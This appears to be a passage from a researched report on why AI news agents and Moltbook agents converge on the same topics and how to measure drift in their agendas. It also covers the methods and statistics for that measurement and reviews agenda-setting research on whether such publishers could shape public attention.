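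Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including consciousness, a lobster religion and hostility to humans, and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. The share of posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% before the shutdown to 4.0% after it. People therefore probably started or amplified some of the most famous material. Agents may still raise consciousness without people prompting them to, as models did in the free-choice experiments. The 10.2% comes from a keyword count, which is one reason it is so far below the 30.9% that Li and colleagues found for their broader theme.

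A regular rhythm doesn't prove that the model chose the topic either. Owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the result to a programmable persona. Owners may also influence topics without meaning to. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' posts on X, using 43 features of topic, values, emotion and style. Agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled random users, even when the agents had no public profile text. Luo and colleagues think agents pick up their owners' interests while doing everyday work for them. The researchers could not see the private instruction files, so those may also explain the resemblance.

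*Form Without Function* (2026) reports an average overlap of only 1.9% between the vocabulary of owners' profiles and that of their agents' posts, which seems to contradict this. The comparison by Luo and colleagues is more informative, because this overlap is always low when a profile is much shorter than the posts. It is the number of shared words divided by the number of different words in both texts combined. If a profile has 15 different words and the agent's posts have 500, the overlap can't exceed 3% even if the agent uses every word in the profile.

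### Narrowing after training

Moltbook mixes so many influences that it can't show what the models contribute. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) isolate one part of that contribution. They study generative monoculture, in which a model's output is much less varied than the material it learned from. They compare post-trained models with base models rather than with human text, because any collection of human writing would also differ from the models' answers in purpose and audience.

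The researchers asked 29 models for a one-sentence solution to climate change, putting each of 64 wordings to each model 50 times, which gave 92,800 answers. The models were a base model and two post-trained models of different sizes from each of eight open families, four fast models from leading developers, and ClimateGPT, a specialist model. The researchers used another model to extract key terms from the answers and sorted the terms into 48 topics. They then estimated how post-training changed the odds that an answer mentioned each topic, allowing for differences between model families and wordings.

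The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the large post-trained models as in the small base ones (a log-odds ratio of 3.8). A ratio of odds can be much larger than the ratio of probabilities, so the topic was not necessarily almost 50 times more likely to appear, as Peter and colleagues describe it. If 20% of a base model's answers mentioned renewables, for example, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 45 gives odds of about 11, or a probability of 92%, which is a very large increase but only 4.6 times the original probability.

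Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less common after post-training. The four models from leading developers mostly followed the same pattern but mentioned nuclear energy much more often. ClimateGPT stayed closest to the base models. When the researchers repeated the test with poverty and homelessness, the odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold and those of mentioning landlord reform fell about 22-fold. Peter and colleagues see a bias towards technical fixes in the climate answers. Universal basic income is not really a technical fix, so the only pattern common to both tests may be that the models concentrated on a few familiar answers.

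The task encourages convergence, because a single sentence about the "best" solution has room for only one or two ideas. A site that covers climate change every day for a year has many more chances to reach less obvious ones. The models also had no search results, and the researchers assigned the subject. The experiment is therefore evidence that models converge on remedies, which are part of how an issue is framed, but only indirect evidence about which topics they would choose.

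### Three causes of convergence

Agents may settle on the same topics because they run on the same models, use the same sources or read one another. An operator who wants more variety needs to know which cause applies. If the agents share a single feed, adding a second model won't bring in stories that the feed lacks. Adding another feed won't help much if the model always picks the same kind of item.

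*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of reading other agents. Groups of 25 agents with different personas discussed four contested questions for ten rounds. The researchers also ran the same agents alone, so that each saw only its own earlier replies. The isolated agents' opinions lost 44% of their variance on average. The groups ended with less variance than the isolated agents in 98 of 108 comparisons, and in 53 runs every agent with an opinion finished on the same side. Both the model and reading other agents therefore made the agents more alike, at least in their opinions and for the three small open models tested.

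Adding agents to a team may also bring in few new ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of agents write research proposals and estimated how many effectively different ideas they produced. Going from three agents to seven reduced the number per agent from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Expert roles didn't guarantee variety. In another comparison, teams in which the model played experts from different fields scored 4.65 for variety, while teams in which it played junior researchers scored 8.08. An AI newsroom that gives its agents different specialisms could similarly end up with fewer distinct story ideas than the range of specialisms suggests.

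There is less evidence on shared sources. Every Moltbook agent reads a platform file that suggests, among other things, sharing something the agent helped "your human" with. Li found "my human" language in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown, an example of one file influencing thousands of agents. But only 2.5% of posts closely followed the file's suggested topics, so the file can't explain most of what the agents discussed. For news, the best evidence is still the Ohio experiment, in which human editors' choices changed with the mix of stories they received.

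In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million Moltbook posts and comments from late January to mid-June and followed 30,076 regularly active agents. They measured how far each agent's output was from the most similar posts by other agents that week, on a scale where identical texts are 0 apart and unrelated Reddit posts about 0.89. The average distance was 0.32 for agents and 0.50 for Reddit users. Over an agent's first four weeks, the distance shrank by only 0.0024 a week. At that rate, the 0.18 gap between agents and people would take 75 weeks to develop, so most of the similarity was probably there from the start rather than a result of agents reading one another. That points to shared models, shared sources or the platform's subject matter, though the measure also depends on phrasing and length.

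The agents' own ranges narrowed faster, by 0.013 a week. Among agents observed for at least four weeks, 65% became more repetitive, while 45% moved closer to their neighbours.

### Where agents differ

Some of the apparent sameness comes from the same agents posting in several communities. In the five pairs of communities that Goyal and colleagues compared, 33.8% of Moltbook agents posted in more than one, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. When the researchers included only agents that posted in a single community, the Moltbook communities were at least as distinct in topic as Reddit's. Individual agents were also easier to tell apart than people were, mainly because a few prolific agents had unusual styles. This is compatible with the distances that Lai and colleagues measured, since an agent can have a distinctive style and still write about the same topics as other agents.

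Personas and models both affect how many communities agents post in. In spring 2026, after Meta had bought Moltbook, Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran 13 agents there for a week (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, 2026). Four agents with the same model but different personalities each posted in four to nine communities. Four with the same settings but different models each posted in one to six. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 posted only in the general community, while Qwen 3.6 Plus posted in six. Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant influence, but their figures for post length support this better than their community counts do. Each setting was tested with only one agent, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

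Having different models and owners may make agents' comments more varied, though still less varied than people's. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports an average similarity between comments of 0.225 on Reddit, 0.321 on Moltbook and 0.458 in a simulation that used a single model with many personas. But the Moltbook threads were about different things, so the mixture of models may not explain the difference.

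The material owners give their agents also seems to affect whether the agents settle on the same topics. About one in eight of the agents that Lai and colleagues followed ranked in the top fifth both for the variety of their own output and for how much it differed from other agents' output. In interviews, owners of the most distinctive agents described supplying theology, slug biology or their experience of volunteering. One advised giving an agent something unrelated to AI, to avoid "agents writing about agents for agents writing about agents". In a survey of 53 owners, 39% of those with more varied agents had last changed the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of the others, who had more often changed the agent's memory. The researchers did not assign these changes, so the changes may not have caused the variety, but an operator could easily test a new source.

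Reddit may also be the wrong standard for news. Its users write about their own lives and hobbies, whereas newspapers buy stories from the same agencies and copy one another. A fairer test would compare AI sites with human newsrooms that receive the same feeds, and it might find that the AI sites' topics overlap no more than the newsrooms' do. Even then, the AI sites' agenda could change more quickly, because a developer that updates a model can alter the choices of every site running on it at once.

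## How to measure an agent's topics over months

To find out whether a model update changed a site's agenda, an operator needs records from before the update. Drift is a lasting change in an agent's topics or frames that is not due to changes in the candidate pool, so the records have to include the items the agent passed over. From published articles alone, the operator can't tell whether a site that publishes more about housing this month has drifted or is only following the news.

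Twenty-six weeks is a reasonable length for a study of one site. Before it starts, the researcher writes down the list of topics, the rules for assigning them, the smallest shift worth reporting and the tests to run. Software then logs what the agent sees and does. Each week, coders assign topics to a random sample of 100 candidates and to the stories the site published, or to a random 100 if there are more. If a topic makes up 30% of the pool, the estimate of its share from 100 candidates has a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, which falls to 2.3 when four weeks are combined.

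### What to log

| Record | What to keep | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Source, time, headline and text of every item seen, plus an event number that duplicates share | Nobody can calculate a selection ratio |
| Searches | Each query, with the results in the order they came back | A habit of searching for housing looks like a glut of housing news |
| Rejections | The stage, any score or reason, and the rest of the batch in its original order | A bias towards items at the top of a list looks like an interest in their topic |
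| Context | The full instructions and memory, saved at every change | An operator's edit looks like drift |
| Model | Exact version and settings at each stage | An update goes unnoticed |
| Output | The text as first published, and later edits | Frames change after the fact |
| Outside influence | Stories a person supplied or blocked; traffic, replies and payments the agent saw | The editor's or audience's taste looks like the model's |
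| Failures | Crashes, loops and empty output | A breakdown looks like a lack of interest |

Storing all this takes little space. RuntimeWire collected about 930 items a day, or about 170,000 in six months. At five kilobytes of text each, they would fit in less than a gigabyte.

The event number lets the researcher count events as well as items. If the researcher counts each duplicate report in the pool separately, an agent that covers every product launch once will seem to neglect launches.

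Kraishan and colleagues logged every tool call with its parameters and results, along with intermediate decisions, errors and retries. An agent's own account of its work can't replace such a log. At least 90% of the outputs in their experiment included some statement about method, but the outputs rarely explained a specific decision.

### Coding topics by hand

A codebook defines each topic and gives examples and rules for borderline cases. For example, a story about tenants suing their landlord could be coded as housing or as courts. Either is fine as long as every coder makes the same choice every month. Each item gets one main topic so that the shares add up to 100%, and items that fit no listed topic go in an "other" category.

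Coders shouldn't be able to tell which items the agent chose. An agent's finished article reads differently from the press releases and posts in the pool, so it is better to code the candidate behind each published story. The researcher removes the dates and mixes these candidates with the rest. Coders need the published articles later to code frames.

At least two people should code the same items without conferring. The usual measure of their agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as:

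α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree no more often than by chance. In one of Krippendorff's examples, Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so D_o is 0.4. Of their 20 labels, 14 are 0 and 6 are 1, so two labels drawn at random would differ with probability D_e = 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095. In another example, Ben and Gerry sort 12 items into five categories and agree on nine. Chance agreement is much rarer with five categories (D_e is 0.812), and alpha is 0.69.

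The measure also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) presents an online tool for people without statistical software. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) uses the conventional bands, which treat scores of 0.80 and above as reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative, and anything lower as unreliable. Ben and Gerry's score would fall just inside the tentative band.

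Rare topics need large samples. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide from the text-analysis software maker ATLAS.ti, recommends coding enough items to expect five agreements by chance alone for each category. Two coders who each assign a topic to 20% of items will agree on it by chance in 4% of cases, so they need 125 items. For a topic with a 10% share, they need 500.

Low agreement often results from flaws in the codebook. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using written rules and no discussion. Their alpha was 0.75 for taxes and 0.73 for fiscal policy, but only 0.22 for the enforcement of smoking bans and −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. For one concept, an adversary's domestic politics, they rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and alpha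 rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, which is still "unreliable" by the conventional bands. If coders can't separate two topics even with better rules, the researcher may have to merge them.

Coders can also start to apply codes differently over six months as they get used to the material. Recoding the same 50 old items every month, mixed in with new ones, would reveal this.

### Finding topics with BERTopic

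Hand-coding assumes that the researcher knows which topics to list. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes a program that proposes topics from the texts themselves. It works in stages:

1. A language model converts each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. A method called UMAP reduces each list to a few numbers, because distances between points become less informative when there are hundreds of dimensions. In the Moltbook study, Wieczorek went from 768 to 10.
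3. A clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds dense groups of texts. It leaves outliers without a topic.
4. The program joins the texts in each cluster into one long document and gives every word a weight, W = tf(t,c) × log(1 + A/tf(t)). Here tf(t,c) is the number of times word t appears in cluster c, tf(t) is the number of times it appears in all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster.
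5. A person reads the top-weighted words and some typical texts, names each topic and merges those that belong together.

The weight is higher for words that are distinctive as well as frequent. Suppose A is 10,000. "Tenant" appears 50 times in one cluster and 60 times overall, so its weight is 50 × log(1 + 10,000/60), or about 256. "Said" appears 200 times in the cluster and 4,000 times overall, so its weight is about 251. "Tenant" therefore ranks higher, although it appears only a quarter as often in the cluster.

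For a study over months, the program should run once on the candidates and published stories from every month. The researcher then counts each topic by week. A fresh run each month would produce new clusters, so topic 7 in March might not be the same as topic 7 in April. Grootendorst's method for tracking topics keeps the clusters fixed and recalculates only the word weights for each period. A topic about cars can then remain the same topic while its typical words change from "vehicle" to "self-driving".

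The clusters aren't always useful topics. Besides its one giant cluster, Wieczorek's first run produced small ones that grouped texts by language, one for German posts and another for Spanish. It also left 368 pieces of text without a topic. Dropping these outliers would distort the shares if they were mostly about one subject, so a person should code a sample of them. The program gives each text only one topic. Wieczorek also had to split long posts because the embedding model accepted only 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

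To study climate answers, Peter and colleagues clustered 12,000 randomly chosen key terms, corrected and named the groups by hand, and assigned the remaining 83,568 terms to whichever named group contained the most similar ones. In a manual check, 89% of assignments were correct. Researchers could treat an AI publisher's log similarly, using clustering to draft the codebook in the first month and leaving it unchanged after that.

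### Using a language model as a coder

A language model can apply a codebook to all 170,000 items in the log, which people could not do. Nakamura and colleagues gave their 14 codebooks to 13 models. In the seven studies where people agreed most with each other, the average alpha between two people was 0.61, and the alpha between a model and people was between 0.47 and 0.64 for every model except the oldest.

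*Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results from comparing models with two human coders on 100 news articles about the 2022 mpox epidemic in the United States. For frames, Claude Sonnet 4 had a Cohen's kappa (another measure of agreement that corrects for chance) of 0.63 with the final human labels. The human coders reached only 0.57 with each other in their first round, but 0.84 after discussing their disagreements. Nakamura's coders never conferred, which could explain much of the difference between the two studies. A good model seems able to replace a coder who has only read the codebook, but it is less clear that it can replace two coders who have discussed their disagreements.

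Small coding errors can also produce the wrong conclusion. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used 18 models to redo the coding for 37 tasks and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the recoded data. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and some set-ups exceeded 65% on tasks such as classifying frames. Newer models may do better, but a model's accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. Wrong conclusions were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, as a modest drift in an agent's topics would often be.

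Baumann and colleagues also showed that a dishonest researcher could make 94.4% of non-existent effects look significant by picking a convenient model and rewording the prompt a few times. Researchers should therefore fix the model version, prompt and settings before anyone sees the results. *Introducing HALC* (2025) describes a systematic way to construct coding prompts and test them against trained coders, using alpha to measure agreement. This testing should be done in a pilot, on items the main study won't use.

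Researchers can use disagreement between models to choose which items people should check. In Nakamura's higher-reliability studies, the models' average disagreement score, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, was 0.075 when the three people were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. If some items remain ambiguous after review, the researcher can report a range. For example, if 50 of 200 stories are clearly about housing and another 10 could be, the housing share is between 25% and 30%. A three-point drift would be too small to establish with that codebook.

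### Why the agent's model shouldn't judge alone

An operator could have the agent's own model code the log, but the model may favour its own work. Experiments differ on the size of this bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), each of eight models ranked its own medical answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds that models prefer model-written text in general, with no detectable preference for their own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, which leaves a smaller bias than earlier work suggested.

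These experiments are about judging quality. For topics, the greater danger is probably a blind spot shared by the agent and the model that codes its stories. A model that treats data centres as a technology subject and never as an environmental one may pass over the environmental stories and label the few it publishes as technology. The coded record would then look consistent despite the omission.

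A panel of models protects against labeling errors less than its size suggests, because the models often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten judges. By the formula used earlier for outlets that tend to agree, the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, making them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, whereas Hossain and colleagues found little difference between same-company and cross-company pairs of the strongest models they tested. Using another company's model is still sensible, but the main safeguard is to have people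 code a random sample each month without seeing the model's labels. The sample should include items on which all the models agree.

### Six measures and a worked example

In the formulas, p_k is topic k's share of what the agent published and c_k is the topic's share of the candidate pool. In this invented example, five topics make up 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10% of the output in the first period and 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5% in the second. The first topic's share of the pool rises from 30% to 45% between the two periods.

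| Measure | Formula | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio, first topic | p_k / c_k | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Odds ratio, first topic | [p_k/(1 − p_k)] / [c_k/(1 − c_k)] | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Shannon entropy, H | −Σ p_k log₂ p_k | 2.17 bits | 1.67 bits |
| Effective number of topics | 2^H | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between the periods | H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2 | | 0.07 bits |
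| Rank correlation with a human outlet | Spearman's coefficient | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The topic's share of the output doubled, but its selection ratio rose only from 1.00 to 1.33, because the topic also made up more of the news. If the agent's selection habits had stayed the same, the topic's share would have risen with the pool to 45%, so the other 15 points come from a change in selection. Reversing the order of the calculation, by applying the new selection habits to the old pool, gives a share of 44%. Either way, the increase in news accounts for about half of the shift.

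The selection ratio compares a topic with the average item in the pool, while the odds ratio compares it with everything else in the pool. An odds ratio of 1.83 means that candidates on the topic were 1.83 times as likely to be published as candidates on all other topics combined. The odds ratio is better for following a topic over time, because the selection ratio's maximum changes with the topic's share of the pool. When a topic makes up 45% of the pool, its selection ratio can't exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2, even if the agent publishes nothing else.

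Entropy measures how evenly the output is spread over the topics. With five topics, its maximum is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, reached when each has a fifth of the output. The effective number of topics expresses entropy more intuitively. It is 3.2 for the second period, which means the output is as varied as one divided equally among 3.2 topics. Neither measure depends on which topics are large, so neither would change if the agent swapped its housing coverage for the same amount of sport.

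The Jensen–Shannon divergence would detect the swap. It is the entropy of the two periods' average shares minus the average of the two periods' entropies. The average shares here are 45, 25, 15, 7.5 and 7.5%, which have an entropy of 1.99 bits. The two periods' entropies average 1.92 bits, so the divergence is 0.07 bits. It ranges from 0 for identical shares to 1 for periods with no topic in common.

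Sampling error alone can produce a divergence of this size. Two samples of 20 stories from an unchanging mix of five topics would differ by about 0.07 bits on average, and two samples of 200 by about 0.007. Small samples also make entropy look too low. Periods should therefore contain similar numbers of stories, and the researcher should report the divergence expected by chance.

For the last row, the human outlet's shares stayed at 30, 30, 20, 10 and 10%. The agent now gave one topic most of its space, but the correlation hardly fell because the order of the topics barely changed. Rank correlation is therefore poor at detecting concentration, though it is useful for comparing an AI publisher with the older agenda-setting studies. It also needs a benchmark, such as the correlation between two human outlets on the same beat. If those outlets correlate at 0.9, a correlation of 0.6 for the agent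 is well below the benchmark, but if they correlate at 0.5, it is slightly above.

### Finding when a change happened

A change-point test looks for the date when a series shifted to a new level. The best series for an AI publisher is the weekly logarithm of a topic's odds ratio, which already allows for the pool. (When weekly counts are small, a topic may have no stories at all in some weeks, and two-week or four-week periods work better.) If the pool is stable, the topic's share of the output will do. A simple version adds up each week's difference from the overall mean:

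S_k = (x₁ − x̄) + (x₂ − x̄) + … + (x_k − x̄)

A change most likely came just after the week when S_k is furthest from zero. Suppose housing makes up 20, 22, 18, 21, 19 and 20% of the output in the first six weeks, and 30, 32, 28, 31, 29 and 30% in the next six. The mean is 25%. S_k falls to −30 by the end of week six and then climbs back to zero, so the change most likely came between weeks six and seven.

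To see whether chance could produce this, a computer shuffles the twelve weeks many times and recalculates the largest sum each time. The sum is as extreme only when all six low weeks or all six high weeks come first. That is 2 of the 924 possible arrangements of low and high weeks, a probability of about 0.002.

Shuffling single weeks assumes they are independent, which is doubtful for an agent that reads its own archive. Shuffling blocks of neighbouring weeks preserves short-term dependence. With two-week blocks, the same data give a probability of 2 in 20, or 0.10, which is no longer convincing. A study twice as long with an equally clean split would bring this back down to 0.002. Months of data can therefore contain much less evidence than the number of posts suggests.

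When the log shows a model update or a new instruction on a particular day, there is no need to search for a date. The researcher can test that one directly with a logistic regression:

logit(p_t) = logit(c_t) + a + b·D_t + u_t

Logit means the logarithm of the odds, D_t is 0 before the update and 1 after it, and u_t accounts for similarity among stories from the same week. The odds ratio changed by a factor of e^b, which is 1.83 in the worked example. Peter and colleagues used a similar regression, with terms for the model family and the wording of the prompt instead of u_t.

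The test shows that selection changed around the time of the update, but an election or a new feed at the same time could also have caused the change. Running the old and new models side by side on the same candidate topics for two weeks would give much better evidence of the update's effect, if the operator can afford to run both.

Testing many topics creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction is to divide 5% by 20 and accept only p-values below 0.0025. The definition also requires a change to last, which needs its own rule, such as that the new level must hold for eight weeks.

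### How many posts and how many runs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a topic's share from 20% to 30%, a study needs about 290 independent posts in each period. Posts from the same day are rarely independent, since one big story can dominate the site that day. If a site publishes ten posts a day and their topics correlate at 0.1 within a day, the formula used for correlated outlets and judges shows that ten posts provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.1), or 5.3, independent posts. The study would then need about 550 posts, or 55 days, per period. Dependence between days would further increase the number of days needed.

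A comparison between two models or two sets of instructions needs several separate runs of each, because more posts from one site don't show what another copy of its agent would have done. Three runs of each are not enough for a yes-or-no outcome. Even if all three runs of one model adopt a topic and none of the other's do, the probability of a split that extreme by chance is 0.10. With four runs of each it is 0.03, and with five it is 0.008.

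If the outcome is a topic's share, the number of runs needed depends on how much identical copies vary. In the earlier example of feedback from an agent's archive, the copies' final housing shares had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. At that level, detecting a 20-point difference between two models takes about seven runs of each, and a 10-point difference takes about 24. Running each copy for another month wouldn't reduce these numbers much, because the variation is between copies, but clearing the archive more often might reduce them.

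Repeating a single prompt can't show whether a result depends on its wording. Peter and colleagues could test this because they used more than one wording to collect each model's 3,200 answers.

### Coding frames separately

Frames need their own codebook, because an agent can keep the same topics but change how it presents them. Kunjar and colleagues used Entman's four elements to describe each frame they found in an initial set of 100 articles. They identified seven frames, including public health failure, racial disparities and global relations. Two coders then marked each frame as present or absent in every article, so one article could have several frames.

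BERTopic doesn't identify frames. In the same study, its clusters overlapped with four of the coders' seven frames but didn't include causes, judgements or remedies. A language model produced 11 frames, which matched five of the seven. They were easier to understand, but even when their labels resembled the coders', their meanings could differ. The model's "global health cooperation" was about obstacles to health care access, while the coders' "global relations" also covered arguments for putting national interests first.

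Some frames are much harder to code than others. Claude Sonnet 4 had a kappa of 0.95 for the frame on racial disparities and the disputed name "monkeypox", which has obvious verbal cues, and 0.42 for epidemic preparedness. A study should therefore report agreement for each frame, since an average would hide the frames with low agreement.

Researchers should measure framing drift by a frame's share of the stories on its topic. Suppose an agent publishes 30 housing stories in one period, 12 of which blame landlords, and 60 in the next, 24 of which do. The count has doubled but the share is still 40%, so the agent's mix of topics has changed but its framing of housing hasn't. Researchers should also code the framing of each article's source. The agent passed on the frame if the source already blamed landlords, and added it if the source didn't. A rise in passed-on frames could come from the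 pool of sources, but a rise in added frames must come from the agent or whoever instructs it.

### What an outsider can still estimate

Most researchers won't have an operator's logs, but they can save each article as it appears, code its topic, and calculate entropy, divergence and rank correlation without the pool of candidates the agent chose from. They can also run a change-point test on each topic's share of published articles, though this can't distinguish drift in the agent's choices from a change in the news.

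An outsider needs a substitute for the pool of stories the agent chose from. If the site names its feeds, software can collect the same feeds in parallel. Otherwise, Media Cloud, an open database of online news, could stand in for the wider supply. Kunjar and colleagues used it to collect 3,314 articles from 131 US outlets, after removing near-duplicates. About a third of the articles that mentioned mpox were mainly about something else, so a keyword match doesn't reliably show an article's main topic.

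Published articles sometimes name the sources an agent used. In the experiment by Kraishan and colleagues, the chain and team designs added a source list to about three-quarters of their outputs. The single-process design did so in only 2%, though it cited sources within the text. Such lists help an outsider reconstruct the feeds but leave out everything the agent rejected.

A substitute pool will have the wrong mix of topics, so the odds ratios will be wrong, but their changes over time can still be right. If the substitute always understates the odds of a housing item by half, every odds ratio for housing will be double its true value, and the error cancels when the researcher divides the later ratio by the earlier one. This works only while the error stays constant. If the operator adds a housing feed in the middle of the study, the error will change, and the change will look like drift.

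Comparing two sites that use the same feeds avoids the problem, because both draw from the same pool. If housing has odds of 1.5 at one site and 0.5 at the other, the first favours housing three times as strongly, whatever the pool contained.

When the makeup of the pool is very uncertain, an outsider can give a range. If housing makes up 60% of a site's output and between 30% and 50% of its pool, the selection ratio is between 1.2 and 2.0 and the odds ratio is between 1.5 and 3.5. The site favours housing anywhere in that range. The conclusion would fail only if housing made up at least 60% of the pool, and checking a few rival outlets might be enough to rule that out.

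An outsider usually can't tell which stage or person caused a change, but data from other sites can narrow it down. If a dozen unrelated sites that use the same model stop covering the courts in the same week, and sites with similar feeds that use other models don't, the most likely cause is a model update.

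## Whether AI publishers can shift what the public attends to

An AI publisher can influence the public agenda only if it has a large audience of its own or if other outlets, platforms or chatbots pass its topics on. The Claude station on Andon FM chose to cover the Minneapolis shooting for weeks, but almost nobody was listening.

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI publishers give housing 15% of their coverage and other news sites give it 5%. If AI publishers supply 1% of the news people read, housing's share of that news rises only from 5% to 5.1%. If they supply 20%, it rises to 7%. A preference that is obvious in one site's log can therefore have almost no effect on what the public reads overall. This calculation covers only direct reading, though, and the effect could be much larger if others pick up the stories. The best evidence on how much larger comes from small outlets run by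 people.

### An experiment with 48 small outlets

Correlations like those from Chapel Hill can't rule out that outlets follow their readers. King, Schneer and White (2017) avoided this problem in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas* by randomly choosing when outlets would publish. Over nearly five years, they recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, many of them progressive, such as *The Nation* and *Ms. Magazine*. Seventeen helped with trial runs and 33 took part in the final design, including two that did both.

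The researchers ran 35 experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. For each, they picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, jobs, abortion or water. Between two and five outlets volunteered, agreed on a narrower subject that the researchers approved, and wrote about one article each. The researchers then found two consecutive weeks in which they expected little other news on the policy area, and flipped a coin to decide which week the articles would run, usually starting on the Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject. Because the choice was random, neither events nor readers' interests could consistently favour the publication weeks.

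The outlets published an average of 10.66 articles on the policy area in publication weeks and 7.72 in control weeks. The roughly three extra articles produced an estimated 13,166 extra Twitter posts on the policy area over six days. The study's best-known figure, a 62.7% increase, divides those six days of extra posts by the volume of one average day. Relative to the volume over all six days, the increase was 10.4%. Discussion rose by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect had disappeared by the sixth.

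Even a 10% increase is a lot for three articles, because it amounts to about 4,500 extra posts per article. Only about 570 of the extra posts concerned the articles' specific subject. If the articles were about protests over one immigration bill, for example, most of the extra posts would have been about immigration more generally. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points towards the position the articles took.

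People who read the articles probably didn't write most of these posts. King and colleagues estimate that the experiments produced 26,720 extra pageviews, or about two for every extra post, but few readers of an article post about its subject. The pageview estimate is probably too low, but sharing must also have played a part. Of 200 sampled posts from the experiments, 90 were retweets.

Results varied widely across the 35 experiments. First-day discussion was about 5% higher in the publication week than in the control week in the median experiment, about ten times as high in the most successful, and 71% lower in the least successful. The researchers kept adding experiments until the results were statistically significant, and note that a rough confidence interval would run from about zero to twice the estimate. The study is therefore better evidence that small outlets can start a national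 discussion than of how big that discussion will be. The researchers measured what people posted, not which issues they considered important.

An AI publisher acting alone can't count on a similar effect. The outlets in the experiment had established readers, promoted their articles as usual, and published on the same subject at the same time. But AI publishers that share a model and feeds might cover the same subject simultaneously without planning to.

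Even a publisher that reaches readers may not change their opinions. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Focus Online, a large German news portal. Some 15,000 people were randomly assigned to true or false stories on crime, the economy, the environment or gender equity, presented either as edited news or as sponsored content. The stories had large effects on people's factual beliefs but almost no effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences. Edited news influenced knowledge only modestly more than sponsored content did. This suggests that people would also learn from an unfamiliar AI publisher if they read it, although the sponsored stories may have gained some credibility from appearing on a well-known site. The null result for attitudes doesn't rule out agenda-setting, because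 people can come to see an issue as more important without changing their opinions about it.

### When outlets follow one another

Intermedia agenda-setting is the influence of one outlet's coverage on what other outlets cover. A small site could reach people who have never heard of it if other outlets take up its topics. American journalists took their cues from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* for decades, according to CU Boulder's *Legacy media giants give way to new and partisan outlets in agenda-setting*. In *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, Vargo and Guo (2017) found that by 2015 the two papers no longer controlled the agenda and that partisan online media played a leading role.

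Sites that publish false news had less influence. Vargo, Guo and Amazeen (2018), in *The agenda-setting power of fake news*, studied online media from 2014 to 2016 and concluded that these sites did not have excessive power overall. They did influence partisan outlets, especially in 2016, and partisan outlets influenced them in return. Fact-checkers had little effect on what others covered. However, CU Boulder (2017) describes traditional outlets feeling pressure to refute false claims, which takes their attention away from other issues. An AI publisher that got a story wrong could therefore influence the agenda through other people's corrections.

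Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Intermedia Agenda Setting during the 2016 and 2020 U.S. Presidential Elections*, compared homepage headlines about the candidates from 443 sites in 2016 and 805 in 2020. High-credibility outlets led on more topics and for longer, and low-credibility outlets never became persistent leaders. A partisan outlet can have high credibility, and the study looked only at topics that outlets linked to candidates, so this result may not conflict with the finding for 2015. *A network perspective on intermedia agenda-setting* (2020) reports that the same sources lead on some topics and follow on others. An AI publisher probably has the best chance of leading in a niche that few reporters watch.

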